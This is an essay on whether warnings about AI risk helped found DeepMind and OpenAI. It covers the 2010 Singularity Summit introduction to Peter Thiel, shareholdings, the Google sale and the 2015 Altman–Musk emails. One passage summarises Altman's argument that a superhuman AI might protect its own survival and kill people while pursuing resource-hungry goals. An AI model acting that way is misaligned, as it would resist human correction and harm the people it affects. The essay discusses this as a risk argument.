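# Did warnings about AI risk help create DeepMind and OpenAI, and what followed for talking to governments?

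## The claim and the people in it

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI (artificial general intelligence), which OpenAI exists to build, is AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Yudkowsky is an American writer on AI who has argued for about twenty years that a carelessly built AGI could kill everyone. Altman wrote in the same post that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped the London laboratory DeepMind get funded when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

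Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023), a newsletter item that reprinted the post, treated it as a jab in a public quarrel, and it may well have been one. Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he has first-hand knowledge of why it began, but he was not a first-hand witness to DeepMind's early funding. In December 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met, so any influence he had on Altman's interest in AGI before then presumably came through writings and other people.

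Some of the people who gave the warnings have also come to believe Altman's claim, though with much more regret. They think their warnings increased the danger they were meant to reduce. Some of them fear that alerting governments to AGI could backfire in the same way.

### Who the advocates were

The warnings came from a loose network of people, referred to here as the AI risk advocates. Its oldest organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 and which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led a second centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford from 2005. Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI led to LessWrong, a community blog where the advocates did much of their arguing. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an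 online chronology of the field, the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, were key early funders.

Larger donations came later from effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the movement, took up AI safety in 2016. The following year it gave $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI. OpenAI was over a year old by then, so the grant cannot explain why it was founded, but it suggests that the people who warned about AGI and the people who were building it were closely connected.

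The advocates wanted what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, and few of them wanted a world without AGI. They expected the benefits of getting it right to be on the same scale as the harm from getting it wrong. That expectation has lasted. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI called on the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, but added in a footnote that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. A listener could accept the promised benefits and discount the danger.

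The early institute said little about danger. By MIRI's own account, its founders set out to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that Yudkowsky had posted a document called "The Plan to Singularity" to several mailing lists on 1 January 2000. The singularity is the moment when machines smarter than people take over the work of invention, and progress outruns human understanding. Yudkowsky wanted to bring it about sooner. Until 2006 the institute's tax forms gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

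Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) treated it as an open question whether a mind beyond the human level would benefit the world, and described design features meant to make such a mind benevolent. He still wanted to press ahead at full speed. He broke with this view late in 2002, as he later described in his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He concluded that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997, to the extent that they made sense at all, would have ended in disaster. He compared himself to a man who had proposed to build a gun, load it, put it to his own head and fire. He decided he should have said that he would not proceed until he knew it was safe. MIRI says that around 2003 it moved from trying to speed up AI to working on how to give it humane goals, a problem now called alignment.

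In the same essay, Yudkowsky addressed the argument that if a careful project slows down to work on safety, a careless one will get there first. This argument came up at the founding of both DeepMind and OpenAI. He admitted that he used to say such things himself, but answered that even the best project available can be bad enough to kill everyone.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, disagreed with him in the comments below the essay. Legg thought that solving the safety problem would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to be the first to build AGI. He also doubted that anyone could solve the problem without a concrete design to work on. Another commenter replied that there was no point in building AGI sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome. The exchange shows that one of DeepMind's founders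 was part of the advocates' conversation by 2008, and that he was aware of the danger but unpersuaded by the proposed remedy. It is not evidence that the conversation made him want to build AGI.

The advocates' choice of audience also matters here. MIRI says that before 2023 its outreach went mostly to technical people who might do relevant research, which was sensible for an institute looking for researchers. But most people able to work on AGI safety are also able to work on building AGI, and the investors who enjoyed hearing about safety could fund that work too. From 2006 to 2012 the institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference backed by Thiel, where technical people and investors met.

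### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute |
| 2010 | DeepMind's founders seek Thiel's investment at the Singularity Summit |
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI that surpasses people |
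| December 2015 | Altman, Elon Musk and others launch OpenAI |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* cannot have prompted DeepMind's founders or frightened rich men into paying to start the company, which was about four years old and already owned by Google when the book came out. Bostrom's ideas might still have reached the founders through his earlier work, because he had been writing about the ethics of advanced AI since 2003.

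The two foundings therefore need separate explanations. The explanation for DeepMind depends on who introduced whom, and on what its founders believed before they met any of the advocates' patrons. The book is a plausible cause of OpenAI's founding, because both Musk and Altman took up its theme before they launched the company. In a 2015 blog post quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". DeepMind already existed, inside Google, when OpenAI's founders made their decision in 2015, so whatever the advocates did for DeepMind in 2010 may also have contributed indirectly to OpenAI's founding.

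ChatGPT came seven years later. In the announcement of 30 November 2022, which the software developer Simon Willison reprinted on his weblog, Altman called it an early demo and "very much a research release". The *Timeline of AI safety* treats its success as the likely trigger of the race among Microsoft, Google and the AI laboratories in 2023. Anyone who traces that race back to a conversation at a conference in 2010 also has to account for the twelve years of research in between, and for a great many decisions by people who had never heard of the Singularity Institute.

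### Four claims in one

"The warnings created the laboratories" can mean several things, and people who argue about it are often defending different ones:

1. The advocates contributed to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI.
2. The advocates were a but-for cause of one founding or both.
3. Large investment in AGI came sooner as a result.
4. The result was bad.

A but-for cause is something without which the event would not have happened. This is a much stronger relation than having contributed. Suppose a new company needs a million pounds and an investor supplies a fifth of it. She has contributed, but she is a but-for cause only if the company would have failed without her, which depends on who else was willing to pay. Letters, memoirs and company records can settle whether somebody helped. There is less evidence for whether the event would have happened without that help, because one has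 to argue about what would have happened otherwise.

Whether the advocates hastened AGI is partly independent of whether they were a but-for cause of either company's founding. They might have been indispensable to DeepMind, yet AGI investment might have arrived on the same date because another group would have founded a similar laboratory within the year. This is the replacement argument. Alternatively, both companies might have been founded without the advocates, but later and with less money, in which case the advocates hastened AGI without being a but-for cause of either founding. The effect on the danger depends on how much time the world lost, if any, and losing a decade is very different from losing a year.

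Whether the result was bad is a further question, which history alone cannot answer. It depends on how dangerous AGI is, whether an earlier start leaves less time to make it safe, and who would have led the field otherwise. Someone who thinks the alternative was a laboratory with no interest in safety can accept everything else on the list and still be glad of what happened. Strictly speaking, the warnings backfired only if the result was bad, so helping to start a company would not count as a backfire if it made the world a little safer.

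Altman makes several kinds of claim in his post. "Helped deepmind get funded" is a claim of contribution. "Critical in the decision to start openai" comes close to claiming that OpenAI would not have been started otherwise, though people also call factors "critical" when they were merely important. "Accelerate" is a claim about timing. The head of a company that builds AGI and the person who issued the warnings can be expected to disagree about whether the acceleration was bad, so the same sentence can be read as thanks or as an accusation.

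### From founders to governments

Some advocates extended this argument to governments. If telling ambitious people that AGI would be the most powerful technology in history led them to build it, telling presidents and generals might do the same, with public money and pressure from foreign rivals added. On this view, an advocate who briefs a minister about the danger risks starting a national project to build AGI.

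The inference also assumes that a government that hears the warning will react as founders and investors did. A reader can accept the whole history of DeepMind and OpenAI and still reject that assumption, since a government can forbid things as well as build them. Someone who doubts the history may still fear governments for other reasons.

In both cases, the mechanism people have in mind is what Bostrom called an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The obvious cases are specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ, or a general idea that a capable reader can work out for himself. A subtler case is an attention hazard, where the ideas or data may already be public and the risk comes merely from drawing attention to them.

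Bostrom's example is biological weapons. Someone who wants to do great harm must work through many possible methods to find a good one. Suppose a country's experts talk constantly about defending it against viral attacks. They have told the attacker, without revealing any secret, that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. The better the experts are at identifying their country's worst weaknesses, the more useful their discussions are to the attacker.

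AGI fits this pattern well in one respect, which is that the central idea was old. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The advocates could still supply attention, and perhaps some respectability. Bostrom noted that serious academics avoid topics that attract crackpots, for fear of looking like crackpots themselves. If AGI was such a topic in 2010, as Altman's remark about respectable opinion implies, then anyone who made it acceptable for people with money to discuss AGI was removing an obstacle to building it, whatever he said about the risks.

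The concept of an attention hazard fits the founders' motives poorly. Bostrom's attacker is looking for a way to do harm, whereas the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI wanted to benefit people and, in several cases, shared the advocates' fears. Bostrom did allow that information can cause harm between competitors who intend none, which is probably the closer comparison. But a warning can give a well-meaning listener a reason for restraint as well as attract him to the technology, and we can't tell in advance from the concept alone which will prevail.

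Bostrom saw that the worry applied to his own work. Three years before publishing *Superintelligence*, he wrote that efforts to study existential risks, the threats to humanity's survival or its whole future, might do more harm than good, although he liked to believe that on balance they would reduce the risks. He did not think silence was a safe alternative either, because clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often persuade people that it must be valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom thought the book rather dull, but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

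## How DeepMind found its first backers

People who warned about AI risk could have helped DeepMind by making its founders want to build AGI, by introducing them to rich people, or by putting in their own money. The charge that the warnings created the company is most serious if the founders' desire to build AGI came from the people giving the warnings, so this section begins with what the founders wanted before 2010.

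### What the founders already wanted

Demis Hassabis, who led the company, had been heading towards AI since his youth. According to Hodson's 2019 magazine profile, *DeepMind and Google*, he was the second-best chess player in the world for his age at 13 and later programmed a hit video game, *Theme Park*. In the summer of 1997, just after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human player of Go. Charles Matthews, who mentored him in Go at Cambridge, told Hodson that at 20 Hassabis already thought certain things had to be in place before he could go into AI at the level he wanted. From 1998 to 2005 Hassabis ran a games studio called Elixir, which Matthews believes he founded only to learn how to manage people. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London to learn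 how the brain acquires and keeps concepts.

The Singularity Institute did not yet exist in 1997, so it cannot have inspired the ambition Hassabis had then. However, a program that plays Go is a long way from AGI, and Matthews was speaking after DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the world champion, when it was easy to see a plan in earlier events. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), seems to place his ambition to build AGI later. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, a blogger's summary of the biography, Hassabis had decided by the end of his doctorate to build AGI and then turned to Shane Legg, a fellow researcher at the university. The summary is vague about dates, and Legg may have had some part in the decision.

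If the advocates' ideas reached DeepMind, they most likely came through Legg. He had argued with Yudkowsky online in 2008, and Millicosm calls him Hassabis's link to a circle that included Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. But Legg also contributed to that circle's thinking. The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011) lists him among those who had done important work on the mathematical theory of general intelligence. In a 2011 LessWrong interview, he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, and he later told TIME that he had first made this forecast more than two decades earlier. If he remembered correctly, he already expected AGI within his lifetime when the Singularity Institute was at most a few years old.

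Legg's fear of AGI was also public before DeepMind existed. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a lecture called "Machine Super Intelligence" that Legg gave to about fifty people at Birkbeck College, London, on 31 October 2009. His last slide set out what he called the Halloween Scenario for the early 2020s, which Wood thought deserved more attention than anything else in the talk. Mallaby writes that Legg and Hassabis bonded over a lecture Legg gave that year, possibly this one. Legg kept raising the subject with people to see how they reacted. He told TIME that many found it "completely bonkers", and that he valued people who could think comfortably about things well beyond the state of the art.

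Legg had also set out his disagreement with the institute in a 2009 blog post, part of which survives in the LessWrong thread *Shane Legg funding safe AGI*. The institute seemed to him to regard AGI as so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could produce anything safe. Legg thought that relying on a single project of this kind meant almost certain failure. He proposed "a kind of AGI VC company", a parent organisation that, like a venture capitalist, would back several promising teams and drop the ones that made no progress. General work on safety would go on in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the effort would turn to making its design as safe as possible.

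Legg's proposal is a plan for building AGI. He arrived at it partly by arguing with people who wanted more caution, and to that extent they shaped his thinking. But he had expected AGI by 2028 for years and had a doctorate in the subject, so he did not need Yudkowsky to tell him that it was worth building.

Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", in a passage quoted in *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the biography. Mallaby adds that Hassabis still shared the belief that the safest route to AGI was a "singleton", which here means a single project with no rivals. Hassabis imagined gathering an elite group of scientists at a secluded research centre, somewhat like the Manhattan Project. "Singleton" is Bostrom's word, so some of the advocates' thinking had probably reached Hassabis by the time he talked this way, though he could have got the idea of secluded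 scientists from a history of the atomic bomb.

The talk of danger may have given the founders a reason to think that they in particular should build the technology. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the AI companies, write that all three founders had a connection to Yudkowsky and believed their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, told the newspaper that he saw no contradiction in this, because the goal was to mitigate the technology's downsides, not to stop or pause it. An ambitious person who already wants to build something will find it convenient to believe that he is the safest person to build it. The belief may still have been sincere, and it may have kept the founders going when they would otherwise have had doubts.

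### The Summit of August 2010

The institute's annual conference was already large by the time the founders were looking for money. According to Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009), more than 800 people came to the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. The speakers included Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and Peter Thiel, who by then had given the Singularity Institute more than $100,000.

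Hodson reports that Thiel said in his talk that year that his biggest fear for the future was that the Singularity would take too long to come, and that a robot uprising worried him less. He thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. The warnings did not make him want AGI less, if they affected him at all. There is also little sign that they made him want it more, since his reason for wanting it was economic stagnation, not the danger of machines.

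The next Summit took place in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August 2010, the dates given in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), a recruiting notice. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation. Hodson calls Hassabis's lecture an alibi, because Hassabis really needed a minute with Thiel. In the lecture, "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", he argued that researchers should copy the general methods by which the brain processes information. He thought it hopeless to write out all the rules of thought by hand, and equally misguided to reproduce the brain's wiring cell by cell. A small logo on his opening slide read "DeepMind", the first public reference to the company.

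Hassabis spoke with Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house, presumably during the same weekend. Yudkowsky introduced them, according to Metz and colleagues. Hassabis told the reporters that he had prepared for the meeting for a year and had chosen chess as his "unique hook" because he knew that Thiel loved the game. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) gives more detail of the conversation, drawn from the same New York Times reporting. Hassabis remarked that the best players understand the particular strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Thiel was impressed enough to agree to see Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman the next day, and his firm invested soon afterwards.

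The published accounts differ over who helped Hassabis reach Thiel. In Hodson's, Hassabis gets to Thiel at the Summit through his own persistence, and Yudkowsky does not appear. Hodson spoke to 25 people, but Hassabis refused to speak to him. Metz and colleagues, who had Hassabis's own recollections, credit Yudkowsky. According to Millicosm's summary of Mallaby's account, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced both of them to Thiel. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length, as well as his collaborators, critics and rivals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a fellow.

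These versions are compatible. Hassabis could have spent a year trying to get an invitation and then relied on Legg's acquaintances once he arrived. Much of the later detail probably comes from Hassabis himself, and the story that he won over a billionaire with a remark about bishops makes him look good. Yudkowsky's part is easier to trust, because Hassabis had little to gain by sharing the credit. The claim in Altman's post that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded is accurate.

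A smaller disagreement concerns how quickly Thiel decided. Hassabis said in a 2017 talk, quoted by Business Insider, that Thiel decided to invest "within the first meeting". He may have meant the pitch the day after the party, not the party itself. In the same talk he said that Thiel had never before invested outside the United States, and that the founders "eventually" persuaded him there were good reasons to stay in London, so at least part of the negotiation took longer.

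In Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, Mallaby gives much of the credit for the investment to Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund. Nosek championed the investment when most people regarded AI as a dead end, and Thiel, who liked improbable bets, gave his partners the freedom to make them. Yudkowsky's introduction therefore got the founders a hearing, but they still had to convince at least two investors. The introduction probably also worked as an endorsement, whatever words he used, because Thiel had been funding Yudkowsky's institute for years and few people had thought about AGI for longer than Yudkowsky.

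### Who paid, and how much

According to Hodson, DeepMind raised £2 million in its first round, of which Thiel contributed £1.4 million, or 70%. Metz and colleagues give the same figure for Thiel and his firm together, roughly $2.25 million at the time. Hodson dates the company's official founding to 15 November 2010, though its first accounts run from 23 September. Either way, the company was legally formed after the Summit.

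The investment fund of Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer, joined DeepMind's second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Tallinn himself has corrected the common claim that he, alongside Thiel, got DeepMind started; he took no part in the first round. This matters because Tallinn, unlike Thiel, gave money to AI safety out of worry about AI. If he had paid for the first round, it would directly link fear of AGI to the founding of the first large company devoted to it.

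Elon Musk's investment fits that description better, although it too came later. About two years after the Summit, Hassabis met Musk at a conference organised by Thiel's fund, and the two had lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there and destroy them. Musk had not thought of this and was speechless. Soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind to be closer to the creation of the technology.

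This is the clearest case at DeepMind of a warning that brought in money. The person who gave it was the founder of an AGI company, who was looking for investors, and the result was a small stake. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* took the figures at the time of the sale to Google from Companies House, the British register of companies:

| Shareholder | Shares | Part of the company |
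|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% |
| Elon Musk (through a trust) | 505,051 | 3.1% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | 13,126 | 0.1% |
| Everyone else | 6,358,011 | 38.8% |

Thiel's fund held a larger stake than any one founder, though the three founders together held about 31%, more than the fund. Nosek sat on the board for Founders Fund, but a DeepMind spokesperson told Pulse that the founders always had a board majority. The last row of the table includes Tallinn's 1% and probably the stake of Scott Banister, a technology entrepreneur. LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, lists Banister among the owners.

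Musk and Tallinn together held about 4% of DeepMind when it was sold. Thiel's fund held more than six times as much, and Thiel had said he wanted the Singularity to come sooner. So the advocates' circle, which had gathered everyone interested in AGI, supplied DeepMind with a rich enthusiast but brought in very little money from people alarmed by the warnings.

Thiel's investment decisions also fit poorly with the theory that the advocates helped by making AGI respectable. He was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would consider the idea, according to *Book review*. By late 2012 he had declined to invest further, on the grounds that the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Respectability would have made DeepMind less attractive to him, although it may have made other people more willing to invest later.

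### The sale to Google

After Thiel stopped funding DeepMind, the founders needed a lot of money from someone else, and researchers were quickly becoming more expensive. At the end of 2012, Hinton and two of his students in Toronto, whose image-recognition program had startled the field, put themselves up for auction. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. According to Metz and colleagues, the auction helped persuade him that he had no choice but to sell the company.

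Hodson disagrees about the financial pressure, writing that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund its research by making games. But in Millicosm's summary of Mallaby, Hassabis was spending half his time looking for investors in California and hated it. Both may be true, since a company can have enough money for this year without knowing how to pay for the next five. Mallaby thinks the sale solved the problem for good because it gave DeepMind a parent with enormous cash flow. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) contrasts that cash flow with the continuing search for money at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic.

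Musk may have accidentally brought in Google, DeepMind's eventual buyer. He boasted of his DeepMind investment to Google co-founder Larry Page, according to both reviews of Mallaby's book. Page then saw DeepMind's program teaching itself to play old Atari video games and wanted to buy the company. Facebook wanted it too, and Musk made his own bid, which failed and left him bitter.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Reports of the price differ. Metz and colleagues give $650 million, Hodson and Pulse give $600 million, Business Insider says more than $500 million, and LittleSis says more than $400 million. At $600 million, the stake held by Thiel's fund would have been worth about $164 million.

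The founders had set two conditions for any buyer. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI the company built. According to Metz and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, offered the founders a bigger payout but would not accept the conditions, so they sold to Google. If this account is right, the founders gave up money because of their concern about safety, which is better evidence that they were sincere than anything they said in interviews.

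But the founders also had other reasons to prefer Google. According to *Book review*, Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, and chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power. It is therefore unclear how much money the founders gave up for safety alone.

A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that the two companies signed a contract in the year before the sale, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drawn up. It gave the promised Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. The source said this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of the technology. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board, whose membership was secret. A board that includes the people it oversees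 is hardly independent in the ordinary sense, though the founders may mainly have wanted independence from Google. The board first met on 14 August 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Millicosm calls the whole plan "a complete failure".

The founders asked for the board, whatever its value, before they had any AGI for it to oversee, and when such clauses were unusual in the sale of a software company. The advocates' influence is easier to see in these terms than in the decision to start the company, although Legg and Hassabis had their own fears and could have thought of the terms themselves.

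### Would Thiel have invested without the introduction?

On the available evidence, DeepMind would probably have raised its first round without Yudkowsky's introduction. Hassabis would still have had a place on the programme and a remark about chess bishops to make to Thiel. He would probably still have gone to the party, and Legg knew other people in the institute's circle who could have pointed out Thiel, the host. Hassabis had planned for a year to get one minute with Thiel, so he would probably have found a way to get it. Yudkowsky's word may have made Thiel listen more closely, and a weaker introduction might have failed.

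Without the Summit, Hassabis, a London neuroscientist whose games company had closed five years earlier, would have had to approach Thiel cold. Thiel, as Hassabis remembered it, had never invested outside the United States. Hassabis spent a year trying to get into the Summit, so he evidently thought it was his best chance. Thiel's group also invested in Vicarious, a Californian company trying to build AGI, whose leaders spoke at the Summit too. The conference may have regularly connected AGI builders with Thiel, or Thiel may have been looking for such companies and would have found DeepMind anyway. Quite possibly, this round would not have happened with this investor at this date without the Summit. The advocates therefore bear some responsibility for the result, though more for organising the conference than for giving warnings.

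Without Thiel the founders would have had at most £600,000, and perhaps less, since small investors often wait for a large one to commit. That might have paid for DeepMind's attic in Bloomsbury and a few salaries. They would have had to keep looking for money while few investors cared about AI. But Hassabis had been preparing for this for more than ten years and Legg had been expecting AGI for about as long, so they are unlikely to have given up after one refusal. By the end of 2012 the technology companies were bidding tens of millions for three researchers, and two founders with a serious plan for AGI would have found somebody to listen. The delay might have been about two years. If DeepMind had started then, it would have had to compete with Google and Facebook for every researcher. The real DeepMind had by that time hired many of the best in Europe, which Hodson thinks was perhaps its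 greatest accomplishment.

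## How OpenAI came to be founded

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Elon Musk had tried to buy the company himself, and he was still afraid of what it might build. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* six months later, and in August Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. According to *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction to the subject, he also called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and gave $10 million of his own money to study the danger. Musk had been worried since his lunch with Hassabis about two years earlier, so the book probably gave him a fuller argument for the fear he already had, which he could pass on to others.

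Sam Altman was then president of Y Combinator, which funds and advises new start-ups. Early in 2015 he published two blog posts about superhuman machines. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he argued that such a machine could kill everyone without being evil if it pursued a goal that took resources people were using, as most goals do if you think about them long enough. He compared this to people washing their hands, which kills bacteria though they wish them no ill. He also thought a program might come to protect its own survival, because surviving helps with many other goals. Bostrom had made these arguments at length in *Superintelligence*, which Altman called the best thing he had seen on the topic.

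In his second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked the United States and every other government to regulate the development of superhuman AI. He thought the American government would need a new agency to do this. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, let outsiders review their code, and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. He wanted the rules to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", but did not explain how a regulator would tell them apart. He thought American companies were so far ahead that a little regulation would not drive the work abroad.

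Altman first acted publicly on the warnings by taking them to governments, and within three months he was proposing to build the technology himself.

### The email of 25 May 2015

The founders' private messages became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's replies to it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation posted on LessWrong, begins with an email from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth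 a conversation.

This is the inevitability argument: since someone will build AGI anyway, it is better that we build it first. Altman stated only part of it. With the missing steps filled in, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing AGI.
2. The outcome depends heavily on who develops it first.
3. Google will probably be first if nobody else tries.
4. We would handle AGI better than Google would.
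5. We have a real chance of getting there before Google.
6. Our attempt would not add more danger than it removed.
7. Therefore we should try to build AGI first.

Altman had suggested in his blog post that the outcome depends on who is first, writing that what happened with the first superhuman AI seemed very important. Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that the first such system might gain a decisive lead over everyone else. Someone who thought of AGI as an ordinary product would have had little reason to mind Google building it first. The warnings therefore contributed a premise to the case for building AGI.

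Altman may well have been right that nobody could stop AI for good, but it might still have been possible to delay it, and an extra ten years might have helped people working on safety a great deal. He had just written that regulation would affect development through financing, because most venture firms and large technology companies do not want to break major laws. His two positions are compatible if he thought governments could steer the work but not halt it. In the email, he promised to comply with all regulation and support it aggressively.

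He gave Musk no reason for preferring somebody else to Google, presumably because Musk did not need one. But someone who distrusted Google had options besides founding a rival, such as pressing Google to give real power to the Ethics Board it had promised DeepMind's founders. That board first met next door to Musk's office, the same summer he was helping to plan OpenAI.

The weakest step is the assumption that one more competitor does not make things worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI built by Google carries a 20% risk of disaster and AGI built by the new laboratory carries 12%. If the new laboratory has a one-in-four chance of being first, the overall risk falls from 20% to 18%. But if competition makes both laboratories hurry, and this adds three percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the overall risk rises to 21%. Founding the new laboratory has then made the world more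 dangerous, even though it is the safer of the two. Altman's email contains no estimate of this effect.

Altman had written that superhuman AI was probably decades away, and in his defence, a small laboratory could hardly have seemed likely to start a dangerous race in 2015. But if AGI was decades away, there was also less need to hurry into competition with Google. Anyone who thinks they are more responsible than the current leader can also make the same argument for founding a laboratory. Each new laboratory founded on this reasoning makes it a little more certain that somebody will build AGI, which makes the reasoning look better to the next founder.

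### From the email to the announcement

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a plan. Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building in Mountain View, with the aim of creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment". Altman thought the safest future was one in which many people held this power. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and when it was not obvious what would be good for the world, five people would decide how to use it. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants.

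Altman and Musk had apparently also been discussing an open letter about regulation. Altman now suggested waiting until the laboratory was going, when he could release the letter with a message about the constraints the world needed. He suspected that more people would support it then. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Altman had publicly appealed to governments a few months earlier, but he was now putting the laboratory first. He seems to have thought that he would be more persuasive once he had a project of his own, and he did not say that regulation might fail or backfire. His reasoning is plausible, but waiting also meant that the laboratory would start building AI before the rules existed.

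Meanwhile Altman was recruiting Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. In *My path to OpenAI*, Brockman traced his interest in AI to the year after high school, when a paper by Alan Turing inspired him to write a chatbot. By 2015 he could imagine spending the rest of his life on "moving humanity to safe human-level AI". Before Brockman left Stripe, its co-founder Patrick Collison sent him to Altman for advice. Altman told him that Y Combinator had been thinking about starting an AI laboratory.

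This conversation probably took place before Altman's email to Musk, since by June Brockman had already left Stripe, taught himself some deep learning and entered a machine-learning competition. If so, Altman was already considering a laboratory when he asked Musk whether anyone could stop AI. The argument that AI was inevitable may still have convinced Altman, but he may equally have found it while looking for a way to interest Musk in a plan he already liked.

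In June Brockman told Altman that he planned to start an AI company within the next year. He asked what the Y Combinator laboratory was for, and Altman answered, "To build safe human-level AI". Brockman decided at once that he had found his partner, because very few people then dared to say they were trying to build human-level AI. He cared about safety, but it was the boldness of Altman's answer that impressed him.

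Altman then arranged a dinner in Menlo Park. *My path to OpenAI* dates it to about a month after the June call, but a later post by Brockman dates it to August. The guests included Musk, Brockman, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher at Google. Christiano had written a mathematical paper with Yudkowsky two years earlier, so at least one guest belonged to the advocates' circle.

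The guests discussed how far off human-level AI was and what sort of organisation could best make it beneficial. They agreed that it should be a non-profit, so that nothing would compete with its mission, and that it had to be at the cutting edge of research. Brockman cited the computer scientist Alan Kay's saying that the best way to predict the future is to invent it in support of the second point. This is a weak argument for such a large step, since an organisation can try to make a technology safe without racing to invent it. The guests also considered whether anyone could build a first-rate laboratory from nothing, and concluded that it was "not obviously impossible". On the drive back to San Francisco, Brockman volunteered to work on it full time.

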